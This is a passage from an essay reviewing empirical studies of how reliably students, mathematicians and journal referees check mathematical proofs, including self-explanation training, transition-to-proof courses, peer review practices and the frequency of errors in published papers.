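The mathematicians all rejected the three arguments with clear mistakes, while the students accepted them slightly more often than not. Weber's eight participants had also rejected all three, so 20 mathematicians gave 60 verdicts without a false acceptance. This is the best evidence that mathematical training makes people better at detecting errors. However, it covers only three errors, and a reader can expose one of them by trying the number 9. Even for these three, a sample of 20 is compatible with up to 17 per cent of mathematicians missing any one of them.

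On the other three arguments, the mathematicians split almost evenly. Two of them chosen at random would have agreed on one of these arguments only 46 per cent of the time, no more often than if they had tossed coins. Over all six arguments, the mathematicians' agreement rate was 73 per cent and the students' was 51 per cent. If every argument either is or is not a proof, a disagreement rate of 27 per cent means these mathematicians were wrong at least 13 per cent of the time on average.

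Inglis and Alcock declined to count correct answers, because they think the validity of the three contested arguments is open to question. If we apply Selden and Selden's key and leave out the integral, the mathematicians were right 83 per cent of the time and the students 57 per cent. The mathematicians did no better than the students on The Real Thing and slightly worse on The Gap, which 7 of the 12 mathematicians rejected, compared with 14 of the 18 students. The difference on The Gap could easily be chance, but another plausible explanation is that some students rejected the argument because they could not fill the gap and some mathematicians accepted it because they could.

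Five of the twelve rejected The Real Thing, which is surprising because Selden and Selden chose it as their example of a valid proof. One of the five said that it had most of the ingredients of a proof, but in the wrong order and without enough explanation. The complaint has some basis. The student writes that 3k + 1 and 3k + 2 are not multiples of 3, then squares them without saying that n must be one or the other. The student also claims a contradiction without having said that n² is assumed to be a multiple of 3. Read literally, the argument even omits n = 1 and n = 2, because the student requires 3k to be positive. A reader can repair all of this in seconds, and whether to do so depends on how generous a checker should be.

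The mathematicians split six to six on the integral argument, which is meant to show that the integral of 1/x is ln(x), the natural logarithm, plus a constant. The usual formula for the integral of xᵏ is xᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1), which fails when k = −1 because it divides by zero. To avoid this, the author adjusts the constant of integration, which gives (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1), and lets k approach −1. At x = 2, for example, the adjusted formula gives about 0.718 when k = −0.9 and 0.696 when k = −0.99, and ln(2) is about 0.693. The author appeals to "properties of e" to show that the formula approaches ln(x) for every x, and concludes that the integral of 1/x must be ln(x) plus a constant.

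One mathematician objected that the author had not said how e and the logarithm were defined. Many courses define the logarithm as the integral of 1/x and derive the properties of e from that. Another worried about how much calculus the author had skipped by writing "properties of e". Both thought the argument would probably work. The proof has another gap at the end, where the author assumes that the limit of the integrals is the integral of the limit, which is true here but not in general.

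Inglis and Alcock's study may have exaggerated the disagreement, because mathematicians had to call each argument either valid or invalid, even if they thought it was nearly good enough. Weber's participants could say they were undecided, and four of the eight did so about the argument on perfect numbers.

### Missed errors or different standards?

Inglis and Alcock propose two explanations for such disagreements, apart from quarrels about style. Some mathematicians may have missed problems that others noticed, or mathematicians may have different standards for how much an author has to justify. If the first explanation is right, they suggest, someone who accepted the integral argument should quickly change their mind after discussing it with someone who rejected it.

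A larger study came close to testing this. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether an argument from undergraduate calculus was valid, and found substantial disagreement. They then showed those who had accepted it a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it. Most did not change their verdict, which suggests that they had not simply overlooked the problem, or at least that they did not think it mattered once they knew about it. But a written objection is easier to dismiss than a colleague who keeps asking questions, and people may stick to a verdict because they have already given it.

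Two other results from the same study are harder to interpret. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. They may have been less alert to the problem, or more willing to take routine calculus for granted. The mathematicians who rejected the argument were also more confident than those who accepted it. They may have noticed something the others missed. But people may be more confident when they reject a proof, whatever the reason for the disagreement, because they can point to a particular fault instead of having to trust that there isn't one.

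Inglis and colleagues conclude that contemporary mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity. The philosopher Marcus Giaquinto disagreed in a 2016 seminar talk, *Mathematical proof*, arguing that the data do not support the conclusion that there is probably no objective standard for what counts as a proof. The evidence certainly does not establish that conclusion, because people who share a standard can still reach different verdicts if it depends on something they have to guess, such as what the intended reader already knows.

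When Weber's eight mathematicians read The Gap, all of them noticed the missing step and saw that the theorem about primes dividing products would fill it. Even so, five rejected the argument, two accepted it and one said that it depended. They were unsure whether the students would have known the theorem. Mathematician A reasoned that the exercise would be silly if they had, so they probably hadn't, which made the argument invalid. Mathematician D called it a correct and valid proof, but added that students could not use the theorem if the class had not yet proved it. Mathematician F would have accepted the argument from Weber but wanted to know what the student had been taught. The three seem to have applied much the same rule but made different assumptions about the course.

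The Gap is therefore good evidence that disagreement doesn't always come from missed errors. It is weaker evidence of a deep difference in standards, because adding a sentence about the syllabus might have removed most of the disagreement. The evidence from the integral argument is less clear. The mathematicians who objected to it asked for definitions and justifications, which suggests a difference in standards, but some of those who accepted it may never have thought about the definition of the logarithm.

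Mathematicians seem to agree about ordinary, carefully written proofs, which suggests that their standards are not deeply different. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments was a proof. There was a strong consensus that the typical proofs, which used standard methods of inference, were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about two unusual arguments, one that relied on a picture and one on a computer. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) also found that mathematicians broadly agree on how people should explain what mathematicians mean by proof.

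The mathematicians in this study regarded the two contested arguments as atypical. They knew that many colleagues would judge these arguments differently, and said that their own verdicts depended on the context. So at least some of the disagreement was about what to call a proof.

Weber and Czocher found consensus, while judgments at Loughborough split almost evenly, and the choice of arguments probably explains most of the difference. The Real Thing and The Gap are a student's untidy work, and the integral argument leaves out its definitions. An agreement rate depends heavily on how many borderline arguments the researchers include, and also on whether they include convincing mistakes. Weber and Czocher's participants agreed in accepting typical proofs, which does not require finding a false step in a plausible deduction.

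Mathematicians might agree about which arguments are better but disagree about which are good enough. Research on other qualities of proofs gives this idea some support. In *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, 2021), 38 mathematicians compared different proofs of the same statement using comparative judgement, which means they chose the better of two at a time and never had to set a pass mark. They agreed very closely about how well the proofs explained the statement.

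Mathematicians rating a single proof on a scale can differ a great deal. Hanna and Larvor's *As Thurston Says* describes a survey by Inglis and Aberdein in which 112 mathematicians rated how well each of twenty adjectives described one proof. One group rated it highly for beauty, precision and usefulness. Another thought it useful but neither beautiful nor precise, and a third gave it low ratings for everything. The researchers found no significant link between these groups and the respondents' fields or career stages. The two studies asked about different qualities, so the contrast may not come from the method alone. But a verdict of "valid" or "invalid" is closer to a rating than to a comparison, because each checker has to decide where to draw the line.

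### The supposed author

Where mathematicians draw that line depends partly on who they think wrote the proof. Davies, Miller and Infante tested this with three short statements, including that there are 100 consecutive whole numbers with no prime among them. For each statement, they wrote a complete proof and a version with some details missing, such as what the variables stood for. The omissions were small enough that all nine mathematicians in the study could follow and judge the incomplete versions.

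The interviewer first said that a colleague had shown the three incomplete proofs to students in a lecture. The mathematicians generally thought the proofs were good, and five said that the gaps were not much of a problem. One approved of the gaps because students would have to work out for themselves why a step was true. The interviewer then presented the same proofs as a student's and asked for a mark out of ten. This time the mathematicians wanted more detail. One said that professors should be able to get away with more, and that she sometimes told her students so.

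The mathematicians also did not hold all students to the same standard. One would have accepted the incomplete proof about consecutive numbers from a student of real analysis, but found it less convincing from a beginner. Three said they would be more lenient in an exam than with homework because students have less time. Another would have given full marks to both versions of the consecutive-numbers proof unless the course was meant to teach notation.

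Marks are a poor measure of what mathematicians think a valid proof is, because they can also reflect how well the marker thinks the student understands the argument. A lecturer who is sure that an argument is sound may still deduct marks for a missing detail if unsure that the student knows why it is sound. Moore (2016), in *Mathematics Professors’ Evaluation of Students’ Proofs*, had four mathematicians mark six proofs by undergraduates. According to Davies and colleagues, the markers often referred to the students' understanding as well as to what the students had written.

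The design of the experiment may have exaggerated how much the author matters. The mathematicians were always told first that a colleague had written the proof, so they were reading it for the second time when they heard that it was a student's. By then they could probably guess what the interviewer was interested in. Only nine mathematicians took part, all from one American university. Still, Weber's participants reported something similar. Six of the eight said that they would not check a student's proof in the same way as a mathematician's, and three of them said that students should have less leeway.

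Four of Weber's participants also said they would be more inclined to assume that a doubtful step was wrong if the author was a student. Mathematician F said that he usually took anything strange in a student's proof to be nonsense, and that he would never finish his marking if he gave students the benefit of the doubt he gave colleagues. Mathematician A said that he would assume the steps in a colleague's proof were probably correct and work hard to justify them.

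This is a reasonable way to save time, because students do make more mistakes. But it should lead mathematicians to wrongly reject more of students' unusual ideas, and possibly to accept more of colleagues' mistakes, since someone determined to justify a step may settle for a weak reason. Neither study measured these effects directly. Davies and colleagues used only proofs that were essentially correct, and Weber never presented the same argument under two names. The mathematicians were also describing their own habits, and this kind of evidence proved unreliable when Inglis and Alcock looked for skimming.

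## How much training does reliable checking take?

The first-year students at Loughborough accepted about half of the plainly flawed arguments they read, while the mathematicians accepted none. A degree, a doctorate and some years of research separate the two groups. Nobody appears to have tracked the same people's accuracy over that time, or compared it with their hours of practice. Researchers have tested the effect of about twenty minutes of instruction in experiments, measured checking before and after a one-semester course, and compared different people to study longer training.

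### Twenty minutes of instruction

Self-explanation means explaining a text to yourself as you read, including connections the text leaves unstated. The term comes from a 1989 study in which Chi and colleagues asked undergraduates to read chapters on mechanics. Students who later solved an average of 82 per cent of the problems had explained more to themselves than those who averaged 46 per cent. Hodds and colleagues adapted the idea for proofs. They expected it to work well because almost every line of a proof follows from something earlier, so there is usually an explanation to find.

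The training is a set of slides or a paper booklet. After each line, students should pick out the main ideas, explain the line using earlier lines or their own knowledge, and raise a question if something conflicts with what they have understood so far. Students are warned that rewording the line or noting that they understand it is not enough.

One version of the training uses a proof that no odd number is the sum of three even numbers, in which the sum becomes 2(k + l + p). A student explains why this is even by giving the warrant, which is that k + l + p is a whole number and twice a whole number is even. Just saying "I understand that this is even" explains nothing. Students then practise on another short proof without being told whether their explanations are right.

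In the first experiment, Hodds and colleagues tested 76 mathematics undergraduates, one at a time, from all three years of the degree at Loughborough. They randomly chose half for the training, which took about 20 minutes, and gave the others a passage on the history of right-angled triangles. Every student then read a correct proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, first silently and then commenting aloud on each line. The trained students gave an average of 6.0 explanations that used definitions, theorems or ideas not stated in the proof, compared with 3.2 for the others. On a comprehension test that students took with the proof still in front of them, the trained group averaged 18.2 out of 28 and the untrained group averaged 14.2.

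Trained students scored 0.95 standard deviations higher than untrained ones, which is a large difference for such a short lesson. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student did better than about 83 per cent of the untrained ones. Because there were only 76 students, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 0.5 to 1.4 standard deviations.

The second experiment used an eye tracker and had 32 students, four of whom were excluded because of recording problems. The students read one proof before the training or the history passage and another afterwards. On the second proof, the trained students scored 7.56 out of 10 and the untrained students 5.56. The trained students also moved their eyes between lines more often, as mathematicians do. Their eyes rested in one place for 301 milliseconds on average, compared with 276 for the untrained students, which Hodds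 and colleagues take as a sign of greater effort. These longer pauses may not be a step towards expert reading, because in Inglis and Alcock's study the mathematicians' eyes rested on formulae for less time than the students' did.

The third experiment took place in two ordinary calculus lectures, 20 days apart, and covered the 107 first-year students who attended both. In the first lecture, about half the students spent 15 minutes on the self-explanation booklet, and the rest spent the same time on a booklet about time management. The trained group did better on a comprehension test straight afterwards (d = 0.41) and on a test about a different proof 20 days later (d = 0.35). The average trained student scored higher than about 66 per cent of the untrained students on the first test and about 64 per cent on the second.

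The effect was less than half as large in a lecture as in the laboratory, possibly because nobody in the lecture had to explain anything aloud. Hodds and colleagues found a significant difference across the two tests together, but the difference on the later test alone would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance (p is about 0.07). The benefit probably lasted, but the evidence is not strong.

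Research in other subjects gives further reason for caution about self-explanation. Ryan and Koppenhofer (2022) found that it helped statistics students learn material but not retain it. Hodds and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which children who were taught concepts directly gained nothing more from being prompted to explain them. Across mathematics education, there is much less evidence that self-explanation works in classrooms or after a delay than that it works immediately.

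Loughborough University offers lecturers the booklet and a guide, which lists further studies that the university's researchers planned, including some on longer texts such as lecture notes. In *New Directions for Mathematics Education Research on Proving*, Weber and Savić (2025) still treat it as an open question which self-explanation prompts work and why.

### Understanding a proof and catching its mistakes

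None of the three experiments asked students whether a proof was valid. Hodds and colleagues asked what kind of proof it was, which summary was best, and what a number in the proof would be if 3, 7, 11 and 19 were the only primes of the relevant kind. Some questions, such as why one line follows from another, used skills that checking requires, but the answers always explained why the proof worked rather than why it failed.

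Self-explanation should help people check proofs, because students often miss errors when they don't look for what justifies each line. But it could also do some harm, because a reader who has learned to find a reason for every line may find a bad reason for a false one, or correct the line without realizing it.

Slips in the study's materials show how this could happen. One of the proofs shows that n is even exactly when 3n² + 8 is even. In the version printed in the paper's appendix, the second half assumes that n is odd, shows that 3n² + 8 is odd, and then ends "Therefore, n is even." Someone reading to understand the proof will see that the intended conclusion is that n is even whenever 3n² + 8 is, but someone checking it has to decide whether to accept the proof despite the slip. None of the ten comprehension questions is about this slip.

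The proof about three even numbers has a similar slip in the supplementary materials. Its last line omits the word "even", leaving the false claim that no odd integer is the sum of three integers (3 = 1 + 1 + 1, for example). The sample self-explanations include the word but don't mention that the proof omits it.

The three experiments therefore do not show how much the training improves checking. To find out, researchers could give trained and untrained readers a mix of valid and flawed proofs and count how often each group accepts a flawed proof or rejects a valid one.

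### Changing the proof instead of the reader

In 1983 Uri Leron proposed structured proofs, which are meant to be easier to read because they give the main ideas first and put the details in levels below. According to Hodds and colleagues, a 2011 study by Fuller and others found that students who read structured proofs were better at summarising the key ideas but slightly worse at everything else, though that second difference could have been due to chance. In a later study, many students complained that structured proofs "jumped around". Because the format separates some claims from the reasons for them, it might make the overall plan easier to check but individual steps harder, though neither study tested this.

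Roy and colleagues studied e-Proofs, which show a proof on screen with recorded commentary and use boxes and arrows to mark the part under discussion. Second- and third-year students spent 15 minutes on a proof of Cauchy's generalised mean value theorem, 21 with an e-Proof and 28 with a printed version. The groups did about equally well on an immediate test. Two weeks later, scores on the same test had fallen by 2.8 points out of 18 in the e-Proof group and 1.3 in the print group.

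The e-Proofs made little practical difference. Roy and colleagues conclude that they led to poorer retention, but the two groups' averages over both tests were almost identical, so the e-Proof group must have started slightly ahead and finished slightly behind, by less than a point each time.

Students nevertheless liked e-Proofs. In a survey, 38 students on an earlier course rated them 25.5 out of 32 on average. In a second experiment, students with an e-Proof put less effort into reading when the commentary was not playing, perhaps because they expected the commentary to explain the proof. This may be why they did not learn more.

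### One university course

Kempen and Biehler directly measured how well students check proofs. The students were training to teach grades 5 to 10 at the University of Paderborn in Germany, where they take a transition-to-proof course with about six hours of classes a week. In the course, they test claims on examples, then prove or refute them, often proving the same claim in several ways. One way is a generic proof, which works through particular numbers using steps that would also work for any others the claim covers. For instance, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a student can write 4 + 6 = 2 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 2 × (2 + 3), then explain that any two even numbers can be combined like this.

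*Pre-Service Teachers' Benefits from an Inquiry-Based Transition-to-Proof Course* (Kempen and Biehler, 2018) reports how 74 students judged four arguments for one statement in the opening session and again near the end of the semester. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to the numbers of students below.

| Argument | Is it a proof? | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
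| Explanation in words | Yes | 55 | 54 |
| Correct algebra | Yes | 66 | 71 |
| Examples only | No | 13 | 4 |
| Faulty algebra | No | 20 | 10 |

Students accepted an invalid proof in 33 of 148 opportunities before the course and 14 of 148 after it. They failed to accept a valid proof almost as often after the course (23 times) as before it (27 times). At the end of the semester, 20 of the 74 students still did not accept a correct explanation written in words, although they had often written such explanations themselves.

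The improvement may not all be due to the course. There was no comparison group, the students saw the same four arguments twice, and they may also have learned from other courses. Not all of the roughly 160 students who attend the course each year took both tests, and those who did may have been more committed. Only the fall in the number accepting examples was statistically significant. The students also judged only one piece of faulty algebra, which gave them little chance to show whether they could find mistakes in general.

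Half of the 74 students were in their first semester and half were further on. At the start, 11 of the 37 first-semester students accepted the examples as a proof, compared with 2 of the more advanced students. But 10 students in each group accepted the faulty algebra, and 5 in each group still did by the end. This suggests that students soon learn at university that examples are not enough, but that more time there does not automatically help them spot a bad deduction. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the advanced group included students who were repeating the course or had switched from another programme.

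Students at Paderborn became less likely to accept the faulty algebra, whereas Segal's first-year students had become more willing to accept an invalid argument that looked deductive. Perhaps comparing several proofs of the same claim made the Paderborn students focus on what the algebra was doing, but no study has compared the two kinds of teaching directly.

In the 2009 comparison of students on different number theory courses, those on the inquiry-based course were slightly better at judging validity. The Assessment & Evaluation Center for Inquiry-Based Learning in Mathematics found that the groups did not differ consistently, even across similar problems. For example, the inquiry-based students more often rejected an argument with an invalid structure, but both groups recognised that an argument based on the look of a graph was not a proof.

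Roy and colleagues mention a 2006 study by Kasman in which undergraduates who had to critique written arguments reported that they quickly adopted strict criteria. But a stricter reader may reject more valid proofs as well as more flawed ones. The improvement among Selden and Selden's students during an hour-long interview is better evidence that practice in criticising proofs helps, although the interviewer asked them questions throughout.

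Software can require students to justify their steps. *The Educational Proof Assistant Waterproof in an Introductory Proof Course* (2026) studied a first-year course at Utrecht University, where some students practised with Waterproof, a proof assistant made for teaching. Those who actively used it tended to write more explicit steps, but there were small signs that students did not see its error messages as feedback. The researchers reached no conclusion about whether Waterproof changed how students learned. The study did not measure how well students checked proofs, though someone used to writing out every step may find it easier to notice when another author has left one out.

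There is little evidence on what courses achieve. In a chapter of the book edited by Weber and Savić, Annie Selden cites a review of 104 papers on the teaching of proof-based university courses, which found too few studies linking teaching to learning. Another chapter describes comprehension tests that may help, because researchers could use them to compare transition-to-proof courses with large numbers of students without interviewing every student. They would still need a separate test with flawed proofs to measure how well students check proofs.

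### From school to research

The evidence on longer periods of training comes from comparing people at different stages. Kempen and Biehler took their arguments from a study by Healy and Hoyles of about 2,500 high-attaining pupils aged 14 and 15. Among those pupils, 12 per cent correctly judged the validity of the faulty algebra and 40 per cent that of the correct algebra. Among university students starting the Paderborn course, 73 and 89 per cent did. Some of this difference comes from the questions, because Kempen and Biehler changed the arguments slightly and asked only whether each was a correct proof, while the pupils had to answer in more detail. The university students also differed from the pupils in having chosen to teach mathematics.

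Hodds and colleagues' first experiment included students from every year of a three-year degree. First-year students averaged 14.9 out of 28 on the comprehension test, second-years 15.8 and third-years 17.8. The difference between first-year and third-year students was 2.9 points, smaller than the 4.0-point difference between students who had received 20 minutes of training and those who had not.

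But the test covered only one proof, which needed little more than prime numbers and simple algebra, so most of what students learn in a degree could not help them. The students had also just been trained to do what earned marks on the test. A more modest conclusion is that many undergraduates can read proofs better than they usually do, and that studying mathematics doesn't reliably teach them to. The training helped students in different years by similar amounts, so the third-years had apparently not picked up these habits on their own.

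Most data on doctoral students concerns writing proofs rather than checking them. Annie Selden describes Weber's doctoral research, which compared undergraduates and doctoral students in abstract algebra. The undergraduates could not use facts they knew to prove theorems about groups. The doctoral students knew which techniques were powerful, which theorems mattered and when a particular fact was likely to help. That knowledge should also help with checking, since filling a gap in someone else's proof means writing a small proof.

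The main evidence on checking itself is still the mathematicians' perfect record on three clear errors. Comparing them with first-year students doesn't show how much of the difference is due to training. People who complete a doctorate and get a research post were probably better than average at checking from the beginning, and those who weren't may have left mathematics. The comparison also doesn't show when the improvement happened. Mathematicians have also marked students' work and refereed papers, and a few years of marking could matter more than the doctorate.

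The studies therefore give only a wide range for the training needed. Several studies of mathematics majors show that part of a degree is not enough to make a typical student reliable. A degree, a doctorate and a research career together are enough for most people to catch an obvious error in a short proof. Reliability might come at almost any point in between. It probably comes earlier for noticing that an argument proves the converse of the intended statement than for noticing a false claim about prime factors, which takes a counterexample to expose.

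### Expertise in the proof's own field

Catching elementary mistakes evidently doesn't require expertise in the field, since Weber's eight mathematicians caught them in number theory without specialising in it. However, four of them were undecided about a step involving perfect numbers, which a number theorist might have settled at once.

Field knowledge is likely to matter more as proofs get harder. In Weber and Savić's book, Elise Lockwood and John Caughman argue that general methods of proof work in particular ways in each field. Proof by contradiction in combinatorics, for example, may use the pigeonhole principle, which states that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole contains at least two pigeons. If 13 people were all born in different months, there would have to be 13 months, so at least two of them must have been born in the same month. A student may know what proof by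 contradiction is and still not recognise this pattern when the pigeons are sets of numbers and the holes are possible remainders.

An expert also knows which facts a field treats as routine, and so which gaps in a proof are harmless. Tatu, Yuster and colleagues (2022) observe in *Abstract Algebra and the Conversation of Humankind* that usually only someone with the right disciplinary knowledge can understand how a proof works, let alone give a beginner useful feedback on it. They were writing about peer review in an undergraduate course, where lacking that knowledge is a much milder problem than in research.

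All of this is inference, because the studies of mathematicians did not compare specialists and outsiders on flawed proofs from the specialists' field. The closest result is that applied and pure mathematicians judged a calculus argument differently, which may reflect different standards rather than different skill. Expertise could also make checking worse in one way, because a specialist who has often used a theorem may not check whether its conditions hold, while an outsider who has to look it up will see them listed.

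### What a short course could teach

Judging by the self-explanation experiments, a short course can teach reading habits, although students may need reminders if the effect fades. It can probably also teach people to read the theorem properly, but this is harder. For example, "Differentiable functions are continuous" is a statement about every differentiable function, though the word "every" does not appear. In 1995 Selden and Selden asked students on transition-to-proof courses to rewrite informal calculus statements so that their logic was explicit. According to Annie Selden's chapter, the students succeeded in 8.5 per cent of attempts with simplified statements and 5 per cent with statements from textbooks. The Seldens inferred that such students could not be expected to construct or check proofs reliably.

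Those figures may exaggerate the problem, since someone can understand a sentence without being able to translate it into logical notation. But a reader who doesn't know what a theorem claims can't tell whether a proof starts from the right assumptions and reaches the right conclusion, so spending a few weeks of a course on practice with common forms of statement seems sensible.

Teachers could also give students a one-page list of mistakes that appear repeatedly in these studies, such as assuming the conclusion, proving the converse and using one letter for two different numbers. Students could practise finding each mistake in arguments that otherwise look sound. But the list might make them overconfident about catching errors that are not on it, so teachers could test them on unfamiliar mistakes. Including valid proofs in the test would help show whether students had started to see errors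 where there were none.

A lecturer can easily teach the rules about gaps within one course by telling students which theorems they may use without proof. But the rules change in the next course, and mathematicians apply different ones to colleagues' proofs. Students probably learn these expectations gradually, by having their own proofs criticised and by reading many accepted proofs.

Mathematical knowledge takes the longest to acquire. A checker needs to know definitions and theorems, and enough examples to suspect a false general claim. A short course can teach these for a small topic, as Selden and Selden's fact sheet did for multiples of 3. A newcomer might therefore become fairly reliable at checking proofs in elementary number theory well before they can judge a proof in analysis.

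## How reliable is the checking of research papers?

A journal usually sends a paper to a specialist, who should know more about its subject than Weber's eight mathematicians knew about number theory. But a research paper can run to dozens of pages, and in most cases only one referee checks it. In *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) investigated what that referee does. He conducted 95 interviews, 87 of them with journal editors, whom he asked to describe a manuscript's progress through their journal. He also collected documents, including referees' technical reports and 120 short opinions on the importance of papers.

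His interviewees mostly talked about highly ranked journals, and several thought that refereeing was less strict at lower-ranked ones. He did not give referees papers with known mistakes, so he can describe how they check papers but not how often they catch mistakes.

### What referees read closely

Many of Greiffenhagen's interviewees began by saying that they do not check a paper by reading it line by line. They first get an overview and then look for the few difficult steps in the argument. One said that they might open a 70-page paper on a well-known problem at page 37, because they had thought about the problem before and knew where the hard part must be. Referees also slow down when a result seems too strong for the methods used, or when the author suddenly becomes less careful about details.

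Referees spend much less time on whatever looks plausible. One referee read the first part of a 34-page paper very carefully, thought it excellent, and "simply believed" the second part. This is a sensible way to use limited time, but it lets mistakes through in passages that look routine. Authors are likely to miss the same mistakes, since they also regard those passages as routine.

The interviewees said they spent eight to ten hours on an average paper, though some had spent 50 hours on one, and one had spent six weeks doing nothing else. By comparison, the mathematician Alonso Castillo-Ramirez, writing about checking published papers with AI, estimates that certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks (*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, 2026).

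Editors disagree about how much checking to expect from referees. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, sent a questionnaire to 27 editors and received 13 replies. Six editors wanted referees to check every proof in detail, five wanted them to check some, and two did not choose. One of the six was nevertheless happy to find a referee who checked some. On average, the editors estimated that 52 per cent of referees do a good job of checking correctness, but this is the impression of a few people who would seldom learn about the errors their referees missed.

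The reports vary just as much. Some referees in Greiffenhagen's collection certified that everything was correct, and others admitted that they had not checked every detail. Editors sometimes ask for a second report if the first is thin, but one reported usually publishing the paper anyway, grudgingly. All the interviewees held the author primarily responsible for correctness. One put the author's responsibility at 100 per cent and the referee's at 85.

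Referees normally know who wrote a paper, and they check established authors' work less closely than newcomers' work. They do this selectively, because an author may be reliable in one field but not another, and some are known for sloppy papers. One interviewee argued that the system would break down if referees were equally strict with everyone. But an editor warned that very good mathematicians sometimes publish difficult, technical papers with deep and subtle errors in the proofs, and everyone ends up believing the results. A referee who relies on the author's reputation is unlikely to find those errors.

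Journals send most papers to only one referee, so they provide little evidence about whether referees agree. Geist and colleagues looked at conferences instead, measuring agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when referees agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.78 at a mathematics conference with 76 submissions, between 0.20 and 0.56 at seven conferences in theoretical computer science, and 0.13 on average for two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences. Mathematical referees do seem to agree more, but they were recommending whether to accept a paper, which depends on its interest as well as its correctness. At computer science conferences, a referee may submit a report that says "I did not check the details".

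### Getting stuck

Referees rarely find a mistake that destroys a result, according to Greiffenhagen's interviewees. Much more often, they reach a step they can't follow and have to decide whether the author has made an error, left out too much, or written something obvious to a better-informed reader. One referee who had objected to a proof in the first round wrote in the second that it was straightforward, and that he or she no longer knew why it had seemed wrong.

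The usual remedy is to ask the author. This worked well for Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which he announced in 1993, though few papers get this much attention. One of the referees, Nick Katz, spent the summer going through the manuscript and emailing Wiles questions. Wiles could answer most of them easily, but one that he could not answer exposed a fundamental flaw, which Katz had missed when he attended Wiles's lectures on the proof. Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired the flaw in 1994.

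Sometimes a referee doubts a step in a proof but can't show that it's false, and the author can't explain it to the referee's satisfaction. One editor could not understand why nobody would give an opinion on a paper, until someone at a party explained that specialists doubted the result but had not yet found a mistake.

### Why acceptance rests on later use

Almost all of Greiffenhagen's interviewees trusted a published paper more than one that its author had only posted online, but they did not think publication guaranteed that a paper was correct. One said that peer review "adds a bit of certainty". The interviewees became more confident in a result as other people used it without finding problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules for its million-dollar prizes similarly require that at least two years have passed since publication and that mathematicians generally accept the solution.

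Using a result can expose mistakes in its proof because it gives people a reason to look hard at a particular step. Someone may need the result in a slightly different setting, or derive something from it that can't be true. Interviewees said that the author is the person who most often finds the error. One interviewee, while correcting page proofs, found a serious mistake that the referee had missed and withdrew the paper from *Inventiones Mathematicae*, a leading journal. Somebody else proved the result two years later.

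A paper that nobody uses is not tested this way, however old it is. Even heavy use may not expose an error quickly. The cryptographer Bernstein's list of faulty published proofs includes a 2010 proof in quantum information theory by Brandão and Plenio. In 2022 a group that included both of them pointed out an error in the proof and wrote that it put a number of established results in question.

How well using a theorem tests its proof depends on what the users read. Weber and Mejia-Ramos interviewed nine mathematicians, all senior researchers at a large American university. Six said they sometimes read proofs to see whether they were correct, though some may have been thinking of refereeing. One mathematician, M4, said he would be "psychologically disabled" from using a theorem if he could not follow its proof, even if someone he respected immensely believed it. But M5 did not always check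 each step, even as a referee. He asked whether the theorem was likely to be true, found the main idea of the proof, and judged whether that idea would work. If it did, he thought the details probably would too.

Weber and Mejia-Ramos use simple probability to explain the attraction of this approach. If errors in different steps are independent, a reader's confidence that every step is right is the product of their confidence in each one. With 100 steps and 99 per cent confidence in each, the product is only 37 per cent. A reader can raise this figure by checking the least certain steps more closely, or can judge the proof's methods instead. Weber and Mejia-Ramos suggest that mathematicians are much better at judging methods than details, and that this could explain why published theorems are usually true even when their proofs have flaws.

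All nine mathematicians also tested proofs on examples to become more confident in them, as some of Weber's participants had. One of them, M5, said he always did this, because he could otherwise "go off-track or believe some things that are not true".

In a later survey, Weber and Mejia-Ramos put statements based on these interviews to 118 mathematicians at top American departments, who largely agreed with them. Inglis and Alcock (2018) report that 92 per cent agreed that it was not uncommon for them to skim a proof from a respected journal for its main ideas before reading it properly. *Watching mathematicians read mathematics* describes an experiment that gives some reason to doubt this answer. Researchers tracked experts' eyes as they read whole research papers and found no evidence of skimming.

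People have good reason to rely on published results, since checking a proof can take a long time. Geist and colleagues quote the mathematician Thomas Hales, who described a fundamental theorem with a 1,728-page proof and said he would be lucky to work through it in a year. But if the referee trusted the author and later readers trust the referee, even a result with many citations may have been checked very little.

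### False theorems and faulty proofs

When a paper is wrong, its theorem may be false or only its proof may fail, and the difference matters to anyone who uses the theorem. Castillo-Ramirez found both kinds of mistake when he had AI models check a few dozen published papers in his areas of interest. The models flagged mistakes in five papers, and he confirmed all five. In one, a 2023 paper of his own, the proof of a theorem misdescribed some of the objects involved, but the theorem still seems to hold. In some of the others, the AI found counterexamples to the theorems.

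Even someone who studies errors can easily confuse incorrect theorems with incorrect proofs. Leslie Lamport said in several talks that about a third of published, refereed mathematics papers contain incorrect theorems. In *Errors in Proofs* (2019), he apologised and explained that he should have said they contain incorrect proofs or theorems.

### How many published papers are wrong?

Lamport's figure comes from 84 reviews that the algebraist George Bergman wrote for *Mathematical Reviews*, which summarises new papers after they appear. Bergman was unusual in reading the papers carefully. Lamport (2022), in *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, judged that 28 of the reviews, a third, reported a serious error. Eleven of those, or 13 per cent of all the reviews, reported an incorrect result. In the other 17, Bergman found something wrong with a proof but did not report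 that the result was false.

This is the best figure for refereed papers because an expert read the proofs. But Bergman was the only reader and may have missed errors, and the papers came from one field, ring theory, and were not a random sample. Lamport also had to guess whether an author had believed each incorrect statement or had just mistyped it. When he repeated the exercise on the first 51 reviews about 25 years later, he again counted 17 errors, though he settled one borderline case to match his earlier total.

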